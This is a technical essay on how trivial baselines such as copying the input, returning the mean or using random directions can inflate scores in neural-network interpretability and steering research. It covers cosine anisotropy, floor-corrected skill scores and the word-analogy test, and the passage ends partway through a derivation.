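# Trivial baselines that inflate interpretability and steering results

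## How a method that does nothing can score well

A trivial baseline is a procedure that lacks the ability claimed for a method but that researchers score in the same way. Typical baselines return the input unchanged, always give the average answer, or push the network's internal state in a random direction. Many claims about what a network represents, or how well someone can edit its internal state, rest on one score, and some of these scores are high even for a procedure that does nothing. For example, a similarity of 0.96 out of 1 is no evidence that a method works if copying the input also gets 0.96.

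*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the attempt to find out what models learn and why they act as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Much of this work is done for safety, by researchers who hope to detect or control dangerous behaviour from inside the model. A falsely high score is therefore harmful, and it is also hard to notice. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six cases from one research programme in which a faulty measurement produced a plausible number instead of an error message.

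### Activations and the tools that act on them

An activation (or representation) is the vector of numbers that a network holds for an input at a given layer. A language model processing the word "Paris" might hold 2,048 numbers for it at layer 10 and another 2,048 at layer 11. Most current language models are transformers, in which these numbers are stored in the residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output.

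To compare two activations v and w, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1.

Explained variance, or R², measures prediction error. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the quantity being predicted. If the quantity has a variance of 4 and the predictions have a mean squared error of 1, R² is 0.75. A predictor that always gives the average has an R² of 0, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

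Four tools come up again and again:

- A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that learns to read a property off activations, for example whether a sentence is in the past tense.
- A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, builds one for an emotion by averaging the activations from ten stories about it, subtracting the average for neutral text, and scaling the result to length 1.
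- Ablation means removing a component or a direction, by setting it to zero or replacing its value, to see what depends on it. If a model stops closing its brackets once a component is gone, that component is a candidate for the job.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The activation for "Paris" might come out as a lot of one vector that responds to cities and a little of one that responds to France.

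### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Meteorologists encountered the problem of trivial scores long before neural networks existed. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the results. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 100 predicted a tornado, and 28 of those were correct. The other 2,703 predicted no tornado, and all but 23 of those were correct. In total, 2,708 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%.

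Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Finley's score was high because tornadoes are rare, and always saying "no tornado" would have scored even higher for the same reason.

In general, a score supports a claim only by its margin over what a procedure without the claimed ability would get. Finley's forecasts did carry information about tornadoes, even though percent correct was not good evidence of it. When Finley predicted a tornado, one followed 28% of the time, against 1.8% of the time overall. Similarly, when a trivial baseline matches a method applied to networks, it undermines the evidence for the method's claim, but the claim may still be true.

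### Six trivial procedures, and the claim each one tests

Which procedure counts as trivial depends on what someone is claiming. Six of them cover most of the interpretability literature.

- Copy the input. The identity baseline is the score obtained by returning the input unchanged. It tests the claim that a method has translated, predicted or altered something. A map from layer 10 to layer 11 has to beat the guess that layer 11 is the same as layer 10.
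- Return the mean. The mean baseline is the score for giving the average vector whatever the input was. It tests whether the output tracks the particular input at all.
- Use a random direction. An isotropic random direction is one that a researcher draws uniformly from all directions in activation space. It tests the claim that this probe or this steering vector matters, as opposed to any push of the same size.
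- Remove random parts. Suppose that ablating twenty chosen components ruins a skill. Ablating twenty others at random tests the claim that the chosen ones have a special role, since a network may break whichever twenty one takes out.
- Shuffle the labels. Take the emotional and the neutral texts behind a steering vector, mix them, split them at random and subtract the averages as before. The result is a construction-matched null, a vector with the same recipe and the same data but scrambled labels. It tests whether the concept does the work, or only the recipe.
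- Leave the network untrained. The untrained-network null runs the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. It tests the claim that the finding reflects something the network learned.

These procedures are not interchangeable. A steering vector can easily beat an isotropic random direction and still do no better than a vector from shuffled labels, because the shuffled-label vector is built from two averages of real activations, and activations do not spread evenly over all directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan that appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions, adds three milder versions of the last item in the list: reinitializing one block of the network, rotating the representation at random, and using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each tests a different possible source of a result.

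Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the same care, and they involve two networks that can be randomized. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two controls. Training an SAE on a random transformer removes what the transformer learned but keeps what the SAE learns. Freezing part of the SAE at its random starting values does roughly the reverse. For a transformer trained on chess games, they cite a score for how well single SAE features classify facts about the board. SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on a random one, so most of the score depends on the transformer's training. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, however, so the SAEs missed a good deal of the information about the board.

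A random-direction control can also be less informative than it looks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separate test prompts from ordinary user conversations with an AUROC of 0.7 or more. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. But their average had to be near 0.5 whatever the data, because if one direction scores 0.7, the opposite direction scores 0.3 and is equally likely to be drawn. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative. If single random directions had often scored 0.3 or 0.7, the average would have been the same, but the trained probe's score would have been unremarkable.

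### Subtracting the floor

The floor of a metric is the highest score that a relevant trivial baseline reaches on it. Given a floor, one can rescale any score so that 0 means no better than trivial and 1 means perfect:

floor-corrected score = (score − floor) / (perfect score − floor)

This is the skill score used in weather forecasting. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) gives the same formula and traces it to a 1985 paper by Murphy and Daan. Forecasters usually take one of two trivial forecasts as the reference. Persistence predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and climatology predicts the long-term average for the place and season. Persistence corresponds closely to copying the input, and climatology to returning the mean. Explained variance already corrects for returning the mean, which scores zero, but it doesn't correct for copying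 the input.

Suppose a researcher trains a map that predicts the activations at one layer from those at the layer before, and its predictions have an average cosine of 0.97 with the truth. Copying the earlier layer gives 0.96. The corrected score is

(0.97 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25

so the map has closed a quarter of the gap that copying leaves. A copying score of 0.96 needs no coincidence. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, and most of that vector carries over. If the addition is at right angles to what was there and r times as long, the cosine between before and after is 1/√(1 + r²), which is still 0.96 when r is 0.29. A layer can write something nearly a third as long as the whole residual stream and copying will look excellent. (Cosines between unrelated activations can be high too, through anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar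 directions.)

A result can remain large after the correction. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fits a linear map plus a constant that takes a concept's steering vector and predicts the change it causes later in the model. On concepts held out of the fitting, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real change. Rescaling the input vector gave 0.44, and a constant output gave 0.31. With 0.44 as the floor, the corrected score is (0.85 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or 0.73.

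A method should be compared with the highest-scoring trivial baseline, not the most convenient one. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, a meteorological paper, reports general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. It adds that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence beats either one alone. By that standard, a rescaled input plus a constant would be a fairer baseline for the map in *Steering Awareness* than the two simpler options, and it might raise the score to beat somewhat above 0.44.

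The choice of baseline can change the sign of a result. Finley's corrected score is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86, against "never a tornado". It is 0.355 against a guesser who issues as many tornado warnings as Finley did, 100, but at random, and who would be right about 94.7% of the time. M. H. Doolittle worked out the second score in 1888 from the same data. Both scores are correct. The first compares Finley with the best score possible without any forecasting skill, and the second measures whether his warnings fell on the right days more often than they would by chance.

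A score below the floor sometimes suggests that the measurement cannot work at that position. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far directions lay inside a small subspace of moral concepts in the model OLMo-3, at the point in the prompt just before the model's reply. Moral directions, which should pass this test, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions with the same spread as the model's activations had a 95th percentile of 0.557. Since even the moral directions scored below this floor, a low score at that position could not show that a direction was unrelated to morality.

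### What goes wrong near a perfect floor

When the floor is close to 1, the corrected score has a small denominator, which magnifies every error. In the map example, dividing by 0.04 multiplies an error in the map's score by 25. If both cosines are uncertain by 0.005, the corrected score could be anything from 0 (0.965 against 0.965) to 0.44 (0.975 against 0.955). With a floor of 0.5, the multiplier is only 2. A corrected score therefore needs error bars, and the method and the baseline should run on the same inputs, so that a batch of easy inputs raises both. The meteorologists' guide *Forecast verification* recommends confidence intervals, using bootstrapping if necessary. Bootstrapping means resampling the inputs many times, recomputing the score each time and reporting the spread. For a corrected score, the floor should also be recomputed on each resample.

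Jeong found an extreme case in the small model Gemma-3 1B, where activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.988 ± 0.002, leaving a headroom of 0.012. Steering moved this model's activations far more than those of other models, by as much as 7,591 units, compared with 17 in one version of Llama. Jeong tried dividing these shifts by the headroom to put the models on a common scale, but this increased the differences between them.

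Even with plenty of data, the corrected score depends on the units of the metric. Expressed as angles, cosines of 0.97 and 0.96 are about 14.1 and 16.3 degrees, and the map then closes 13% of the gap instead of 25%. Wheatcroft raises two further objections. The first is that a perfect score may be out of reach for any method, so a corrected score of 0.6 could already be the best possible. For a related purpose, *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) replaces the perfect score in the formula with the score of a strong deep-learning model. The second objection is that the corrected score is biased in small samples. For two equally skilled forecasting systems with independent normally distributed errors, the expected skill score on squared error over N forecasts is −2/(N − 2), not 0. That is −0.25 for ten forecasts and a negligible −0.002 for a thousand. Wheatcroft prefers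 the plain difference between the two scores, which has no such bias. In the example that difference is 0.01, but a reader who sees only that number cannot tell that the largest possible gain was 0.04.

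## Why unrelated activations already look alike

A method can also get a high cosine without using its input. In many language models, the activations for two unrelated texts, such as a recipe and a tax form, have a cosine of 0.9 or more, so a method that returned the activation of some other text would score that high too. Researchers usually measure this anisotropy by the random-pair cosine, the average cosine between activations of unrelated inputs at one layer. The random-pair cosine would be about 0 if activations were spread evenly over all directions.

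### A shared mean and the square root of c

The simplest explanation is that every activation contains the same large vector. Write the activation for input i as

xᵢ = m + eᵢ

Here m is the mean over all inputs, and eᵢ is the part specific to input i, which averages to zero and is independent from one input to the next. Let σ² be the average squared length of eᵢ (its variance). The dot product of two unrelated activations is

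x₁ · x₂ = ‖m‖² + m · e₁ + m · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

The last three terms average to zero, and they are usually small if the variation spreads over many dimensions. The squared length of each activation is about ‖m‖² + σ² for the same reason. Dividing one by the other gives the random-pair cosine:

c = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + σ²)

If m has length 10 and the specific parts have a typical length of 5, c is 100/125, or 0.8, even though the texts have nothing in common.

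Now suppose that a method returns m for every input. Its dot product with an activation averages ‖m‖², and the two lengths are ‖m‖ and √(‖m‖² + σ²), so

cos(m, x) ≈ ‖m‖ / √(‖m‖² + σ²) = √c

The mean therefore scores higher than another activation would, because it has no deviation of its own. When c is 0.95, the mean baseline is 0.975, and when c is 0.99, it is 0.995. At a layer where c is 0.95, a method that reconstructs activations with an average cosine of 0.98 has closed only about a fifth of the gap between the mean baseline and a perfect cosine of 1.

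The square-root rule doesn't need the independence assumption. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) is one of many sources for the identity behind it, which is that the squared length of a mean equals the average of all pairwise dot products. If the activations are first scaled to length 1, those dot products are cosines with average c, so the mean has length √c (ignoring the pairs of a vector with itself, which matter only in small samples). The average cosine between the activations and their mean is also √c, and no other fixed vector has a higher average.

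Real models follow the rule closely. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measured the random-pair cosine c in three code models, along with the length of the mean activation divided by the average activation length. This ratio should be close to √c when activations have similar lengths.

| Model | Random-pair cosine, lowest and highest layer | Square root of these | Measured ratio, lowest and highest layer |
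|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.92–0.97 |
| CodeLlama | 0.74–0.97 | 0.86–0.98 | 0.85–0.99 |
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |

High cosines also hide large changes. If we add to an activation a vector at right angles to it and a tenth of its length, the cosine between before and after is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or 0.995. At a layer where c is 0.99, the part of an activation that is specific to its input is also only √(1 − 0.99), or a tenth, of the total length, so the edit is as large as everything that distinguishes this text from any other. Replacing the activation with the mean, which erases the specific part, would also give a cosine of 0.995.

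### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), an early study of this in language models, compared random words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. The usual picture is a narrow cone, with all activations close to one axis.

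The formula for c roughly reproduces the lower figure. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages GPT-2's activations for each vocabulary item and measures how far these averages are from the overall mean. In the early and middle layers the distance is about 0.8 times the mean's length, which gives c = 1/(1 + 0.8²), or 0.61. In the last layer it falls to 0.3 times the mean's length, and c rises to 0.92.

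Ethayarajh measured how much a word's activation depends on its context by averaging the cosine between the same word's activations in different sentences. An average of 0.95 would mean that context hardly mattered if randomly chosen words had a cosine near 0, but if they averaged 0.99, it would mean that the word's activations differed more from each other than those of random words do. Ethayarajh therefore computed the average cosine between randomly chosen words at each layer and subtracted it.

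However, subtracting c without also dividing by the headroom, 1 − c, lowers the maximum possible score as c rises. A word with exactly the same activation in every sentence gets an adjusted score of 0.4 when c is 0.6 and 0.01 when c is 0.99. In GPT-2's last layers, where c is close to 1, the adjusted score has to be near or below zero, regardless of how much a word's activation varies between sentences. Some of Ethayarajh's evidence that higher layers are more context-specific may come from this shrinking range.

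Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, then measured how much each coordinate contributes to the high cosines. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied about 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems with one fixed vector per word, had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13 between random words and no dominant coordinate.

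A large coordinate that is nearly constant raises all cosines by a similar amount and mostly preserves the order of pairs from most to least similar. A coordinate that varies a lot decides which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for the second effect by deleting the top coordinate and recomputing every cosine. In BERT's second-to-last layer the new cosines explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones, so the original measure had mostly been reading one coordinate. Yet when they set single coordinates to zero and recorded how much the model's word predictions changed, the coordinates that dominated cosine did not dominate the predictions. (The mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer.)

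Variance can also be uneven without a shared mean, in which case the average cosine of random pairs doesn't reveal it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examines whether each Llama layer partly cancels what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Its null compares the contributions of adjacent layers on different tokens. Their average cosine was −0.004, which looks isotropic, but the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 (1/√4096) expected for vectors spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. The spread is wider because each layer's contributions cluster in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions. The paper's cutoff for a cancellation, a cosine of −0.1, is therefore about three standard deviations from the null, rather than the six it would be if the null were isotropic.

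Nobody has settled what causes anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proposals. Some researchers attribute it to the common practice of using the same matrix to read words in and to predict them, some to the way rare words affect training, and some to self-attention, the operation by which transformers combine information across positions. Bernas and colleagues add the proposal that training amplifies a few directions that already organize the data. In support, they fitted small sets of directions to activations during training and found that the gradients (the signals that update the network) had more of their energy in these sets than in control sets of the same size. The proposals are compatible with one another.

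### One model, several values of c

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured anisotropy in twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using twenty plain sentences such as "Today is Tuesday." The random-pair cosine ranged from 0.491 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. By the square-root rule, returning the mean would score about 0.70 in Mistral and 0.998 in Gemma, so a cosine of 0.9 would be a good result in Mistral but worse than the trivial baseline in Gemma. Jeong could not determine how much of Gemma's value comes from the model itself and how much from low numerical precision, which made the deeper layers unstable.

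Larger models were less anisotropic in Jeong's sample, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between size and anisotropy. But *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found anisotropy of 0.86 to 0.99 across 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In the BLOOM family, it was 0.86 for the 560-million-parameter model and 0.95 for the 7.1-billion-parameter one. The two studies used different texts and chose their layers by different criteria, so I would not treat either trend as a general effect of model size.

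The cosine between unrelated activations also depends on which vector one takes from the model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) runs ten unrelated sentences, on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, through Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from word to word instead of using attention. The final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for the averaged token outputs on the same sentences. In a model that generates both text and images, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.75 between two random text activations, 0.74 between two image activations, and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation.

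Averaging over tokens also raises the cosine between unrelated activations. In the shared-mean model, averaging k independent tokens divides σ² by k, so a c of 0.6 for single tokens becomes 0.94 for averages of ten. Tokens in a real sentence are not independent, so the rise will usually be smaller. A random-pair cosine is a fair baseline only if it comes from the same layer, position and kind of averaging as the score it is meant to correct.

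### Four measures of the same thing

Holmström and colleagues studied a case in which the geometry changes the conclusion. Multilingual models often use similar activations for the same content in different languages, and researchers have several ways to score this sharing. The study compared four:

- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether sentences that are close together in one language's activations are also close together in another's.
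- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) correlates each neuron's activations on sentences in one language with its activations on their translations.
- GMM dominance keeps only the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) that hold 98% of the variance, fits a cloud of points for each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at each token's five nearest neighbours in the full space and scores how far they mix languages.

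To check the metrics independently, the researchers fine-tuned each model on English tasks and tested it in other languages. They averaged the results over five tasks into a transfer score and measured how well each metric predicted it.

| Metric | Rank correlation with transfer | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value when shuffling only within model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.14 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |
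| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| ILO | 0.90 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |

The last column matters because models from one family share data and design. ANC separates good families from bad ones but does not reliably identify the better model within a family. Only ILO passed every control, including one for model size.

The metrics disagree most about XGLM, a model trained on 30 languages. Its 4.5-billion-parameter version has a GMM dominance of 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT, although its transfer score is 0.55 against OPT's 0.41. ILO gives XGLM 0.44 and OPT 0.15. The projection explains the disagreement. In every model with high GMM dominance, two principal components held 98% of the variance at the layer where the score peaked, so the metric discarded all the other dimensions, in some models more than 5,000. The languages' clouds overlapped because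 the information that distinguishes languages was in the discarded dimensions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language, and at the layers with high scores, the probes were at chance on the retained components and 96–99% accurate on the discarded dimensions.

CKA stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 in all 21 models, and Holmström and colleagues suspect that the shared direction inflated it. But linear CKA normally subtracts the mean before comparing activations, so a few directions with very high variance are a more likely cause. A shared mean can affect ILO in principle, but subtracting it changed the scores by only 0.003 on average.

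The evidence for ILO is good but not conclusive. The 21 models come from only five families, and without OPT the correlation falls to 0.78. ILO and transfer may also both depend on how closely languages mix locally, in which case the metric would partly measure the same thing as the transfer test. Holmström and colleagues therefore recommend ILO as the metric that held up under their controls, not as a validated measure of sharing.

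### What each remedy removes, and what it can destroy

Correcting for anisotropy after computing cosines can leave a comparison between models unchanged. Jeong listed the cosines between 21 emotion vectors in each model and correlated the lists. The correlations were 0.74 to 0.92 between instruction-tuned models from five families, but only about 0.2 between the base Gemma-3 1B and each other model. Jeong first tried to adjust each list by subtracting a value based on the model's anisotropy and dividing by the list's spread. This didn't change the correlations, because shifting or rescaling a list never does. To change them, a correction has to be applied to the activations before the cosines are computed.

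Subtracting the mean activation, or centring, brings the random-pair cosine to 0 in the shared-mean model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why this matters for metrics that match neurons to concepts. Adding 1 to all of a neuron's activations changes nothing functionally, because the next layer can absorb the constant, but it cut the success of cosine from about 0.9 or more to below 0.05 and left the other metrics unchanged. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which is cosine after centring. The order of steps also matters. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), scaling a model's output word vectors to length 1 nearly destroyed the pattern of their dot products with a reference vector unless the vectors were centred first.

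Centring creates its own artefacts. If n centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(n − 1). Two vectors centred on their midpoint are always exact opposites, and 21 emotion vectors have an average cosine of −0.05, so a slightly negative cosine between two emotions does not show that they are opposed. Centring can also improve a score for the wrong reason. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's similarities between demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered the correlation within each type of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The overall gain came from putting different types on a common scale, and the paper kept the uncentred vectors.

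Centring does not remove other confounds, such as program length. Earlier studies had named the C family or Go as the centre of the space of programming languages. Diera and colleagues found that a language's similarity to English descriptions could depend heavily on the length of its programs, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. After they centred the activations and matched the programs by length, no single central language remained.

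Removing the top principal components eliminates directions that vary too much, which centring leaves in place. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested this on nineteen sentence-embedding models, scoring each by the rank correlation between its cosines and the labels in seven datasets of sentence pairs. In the nine models where one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, removing ten components raised the average score from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten, it lowered the score by 0.014 because the top components carried real information. Removing the top ten components from the first group also shrank the advantage of other metrics over cosine by 87%, compared with 10% for ten random directions, so the effect was specific to the dominant directions.

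Whitening goes further and rescales every direction to the same variance. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies it to a test for bias based on the cosines between sets of words. The test takes differences between cosines, so a uniform increase would cancel out, but uneven variance can inflate or hide a bias. However, whitening magnifies directions in which activations barely vary, and these may be mostly noise. It also needs a lot of data. For example, 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each are too few to estimate the variance in at least 3,097 directions. Timkey and van Schijndel used a milder version, standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity and removed the apparent decline in quality in later layers.

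Rank-based metrics compare only the order of the coordinates, without modifying the activations, so a value of 180 counts only as the largest. They discard the sizes of differences and depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the whole space changes the ranks but not the cosines. Nearest-neighbour measures such as ILO do not depend on the axes, but every activation has five nearest neighbours however far away they are, so a neighbour count cannot distinguish a tight cluster from a few isolated points.

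A researcher can also support the claim with evidence other than cosine. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) built hybrid activations in image classifiers by combining the magnitudes from one image with the signs (or, for complex numbers, the phases) from another. The hybrids had an inflated cosine with the image that supplied the signs, and Yıldırım compared it with the cosine between the two original images at the same layer. But the main evidence was the classifier's output. By the last block, the predicted class matched that of the image that supplied the signs or phases in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the model.

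### Is cosine itself at fault?

In 2024 Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus argued that the cosine between learned vectors can be arbitrary. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, restates their argument before answering it. A simple recommender system gives each user and each film a vector and predicts a rating from their dot product. Two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the second by 3, then do the reverse to every user, all predicted ratings stay the same. But the two films are now (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3), and their cosine is 0.98. Both versions score equally well on the training objective.

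Bouhsine accepts the mathematics and blames the training objective. If training forces every vector to have length 1, as many systems for search and sentence similarity do, this rescaling is no longer available, and cosine ranks pairs exactly as ordinary distance does. Bouhsine concedes that scaling vectors to length 1 after training does not help, since the arbitrary stretching is already in them. Most interpretability work is on the wrong side of this line, because it takes cosines between activations of language models that nobody trained for cosine. (The proof does not carry over exactly to transformers, where normalization steps tie the coordinates together.)

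Embeddings trained as length-1 vectors can still crowd into one region. Parupudi's sample includes E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite its cosine training objective, and multilingual BERT, a plain language model that is well spread. In both cases the geometry predicted whether cosine was a good choice, and the training objective did not. The best of eighteen alternative metrics beat cosine by an average of 0.001 across the ten well-spread models and 0.055 across the nine crowded ones, where a rank-based metric alone gained 0.053. These gains had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate, but only 0.69 with the random-pair cosine. This fits the earlier distinction that a shared mean raises cosines overall, while uneven variance does more to scramble their order.

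A high c is also not a defect in the model. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that a fully isotropic space can be incompatible with clustered activations, and that keeping or increasing anisotropy during training can be useful. They suggest that anisotropy may reflect a helpful reduction in the number of dimensions a model uses. In the multilingual comparison, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best between languages, and both had random-pair cosines of 0.99. Jeong advises treating cosine comparisons as unreliable above roughly 0.95, a threshold based only on the Gemma-3 family. Cosine measurements of Qwen3 and SmolLM3 would therefore need a warning, but the threshold doesn't measure the quality of the models.

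## Word analogies solved without the analogy

The word analogy test, the best-known demonstration that directions in a vector space carry meaning, also uses cosine similarity to pick answers. It is the earliest well-documented case in this field of a trivial baseline accounting for much of a score.

### King minus man plus woman

An analogy question gives three words and asks for a fourth, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?" Call the complete pair a and a*, and the incomplete pair b and b*. Here a is "man", a* is "woman", b is "king" and the missing b* is "queen". Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took one vector per word from a neural language model and computed

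x = b + (a* − a)

To answer a question such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", the offset method subtracts the vector for "see" from the vector for "saw", adds the vector for "return", and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. This method solved almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions, while guessing solves a small fraction of a percent.

Mikolov and colleagues also drew a conclusion about the space itself. They proposed that all pairs of words in a relation differ by the same constant offset, so that one direction would stand for gender and another for the plural. (Steering vectors apply the same idea to a model's activations.)

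The test set that became standard came out the same year, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013). It has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, in 14 categories. The paper mentions in a parenthesis that the search discards the three words given in the question. The formula printed in the earlier paper does not exclude them.

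### The rule that removes the usual answer

Without the rule that excludes the question words, the offset method usually returns one of them. When Linzen (2016) dropped the rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word to x was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so king minus man plus woman usually gives king. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found that accuracy on the widely used Google News vectors fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when they allowed the question words as answers.

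So the method mostly returns its input, b, and the exclusion rule replaces it with the second-ranked word. Copying b now scores zero, but the next most trivial answer, the nearest neighbour of b, is still allowed and often correct. For example, the nearest neighbour of "scream" may well be "screaming", whichever pair of words came before it in the question.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already shown why nearness matters so much. If all word vectors have length 1, the offset method chooses the word w with the highest value of

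cos(w, b) + cos(w, a*) − cos(w, a)

When a and a* are similar words, the last two terms nearly cancel, and what remains is similarity to b.

### Linzen's baselines

Linzen measured the problem using functions that leave out or distort part of the question. Each function returns the word nearest to a target vector, excluding the words in the question.

| Function | Target vector | What changes |
|---|---|---|
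| Offset method | b + a* − a | Nothing |
| ONLY-B | b | Ignores the first pair |
| IGNORE-A | b + a* | Uses no offset |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) | Goes the wrong way |
| REVERSE | b* − (a* − a) | Asks for b, given b* |

The vectors came from three word2vec spaces trained on web text and Wikipedia, with context windows of two, five or ten words on either side of each word. In the five-word space, ONLY-B solved 70% of the plural questions, and moving in the opposite direction from the correct one solved 45%. The plural questions therefore mostly test whether "bananas" is close to "banana", which can be true without any consistent plural direction.

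The offset method beat these baselines in every category, but by very different margins. The baselines did poorly on adjectives and their superlatives, so the offset contributed most of the score in that category.

Reversing the questions is a separate check. If Chicago and Illinois differ by the same offset as Sacramento and California, subtracting that offset from the states should lead back to the cities. But accuracy on US cities fell from 0.69 to 0.17 when the questions were reversed. Some of this drop may occur because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. However, accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.53 on common capitals, where each country has only one correct answer. The average drop over all categories was 0.11. The changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes for ONLY-B, which uses no offset.

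Subtracting a baseline changes which space looks best. In the table below, the baseline scores are calculated from the margins Linzen reports, and the last column uses the higher baseline, IGNORE-A, as the floor.

| Context window | Offset method | ONLY-B | Margin over ONLY-B | IGNORE-A | Floor-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
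| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The two-word space has the lowest raw score but the largest margin over either baseline, so it gives the most evidence for consistent offsets. Its lead in corrected score depends on which baseline is used as the floor. With ONLY-B, the corrected scores are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44, and the two-word and five-word spaces tie. IGNORE-A is arguably the fairer floor, since a* indicates what kind of word the answer should be (a state, a plural) without supplying an offset.

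### Three terms in one score

A small margin over a baseline leaves open whether the offsets are parallel. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two questions with some algebra. Write the offsets as oₐ = a* − a and o_b = b* − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

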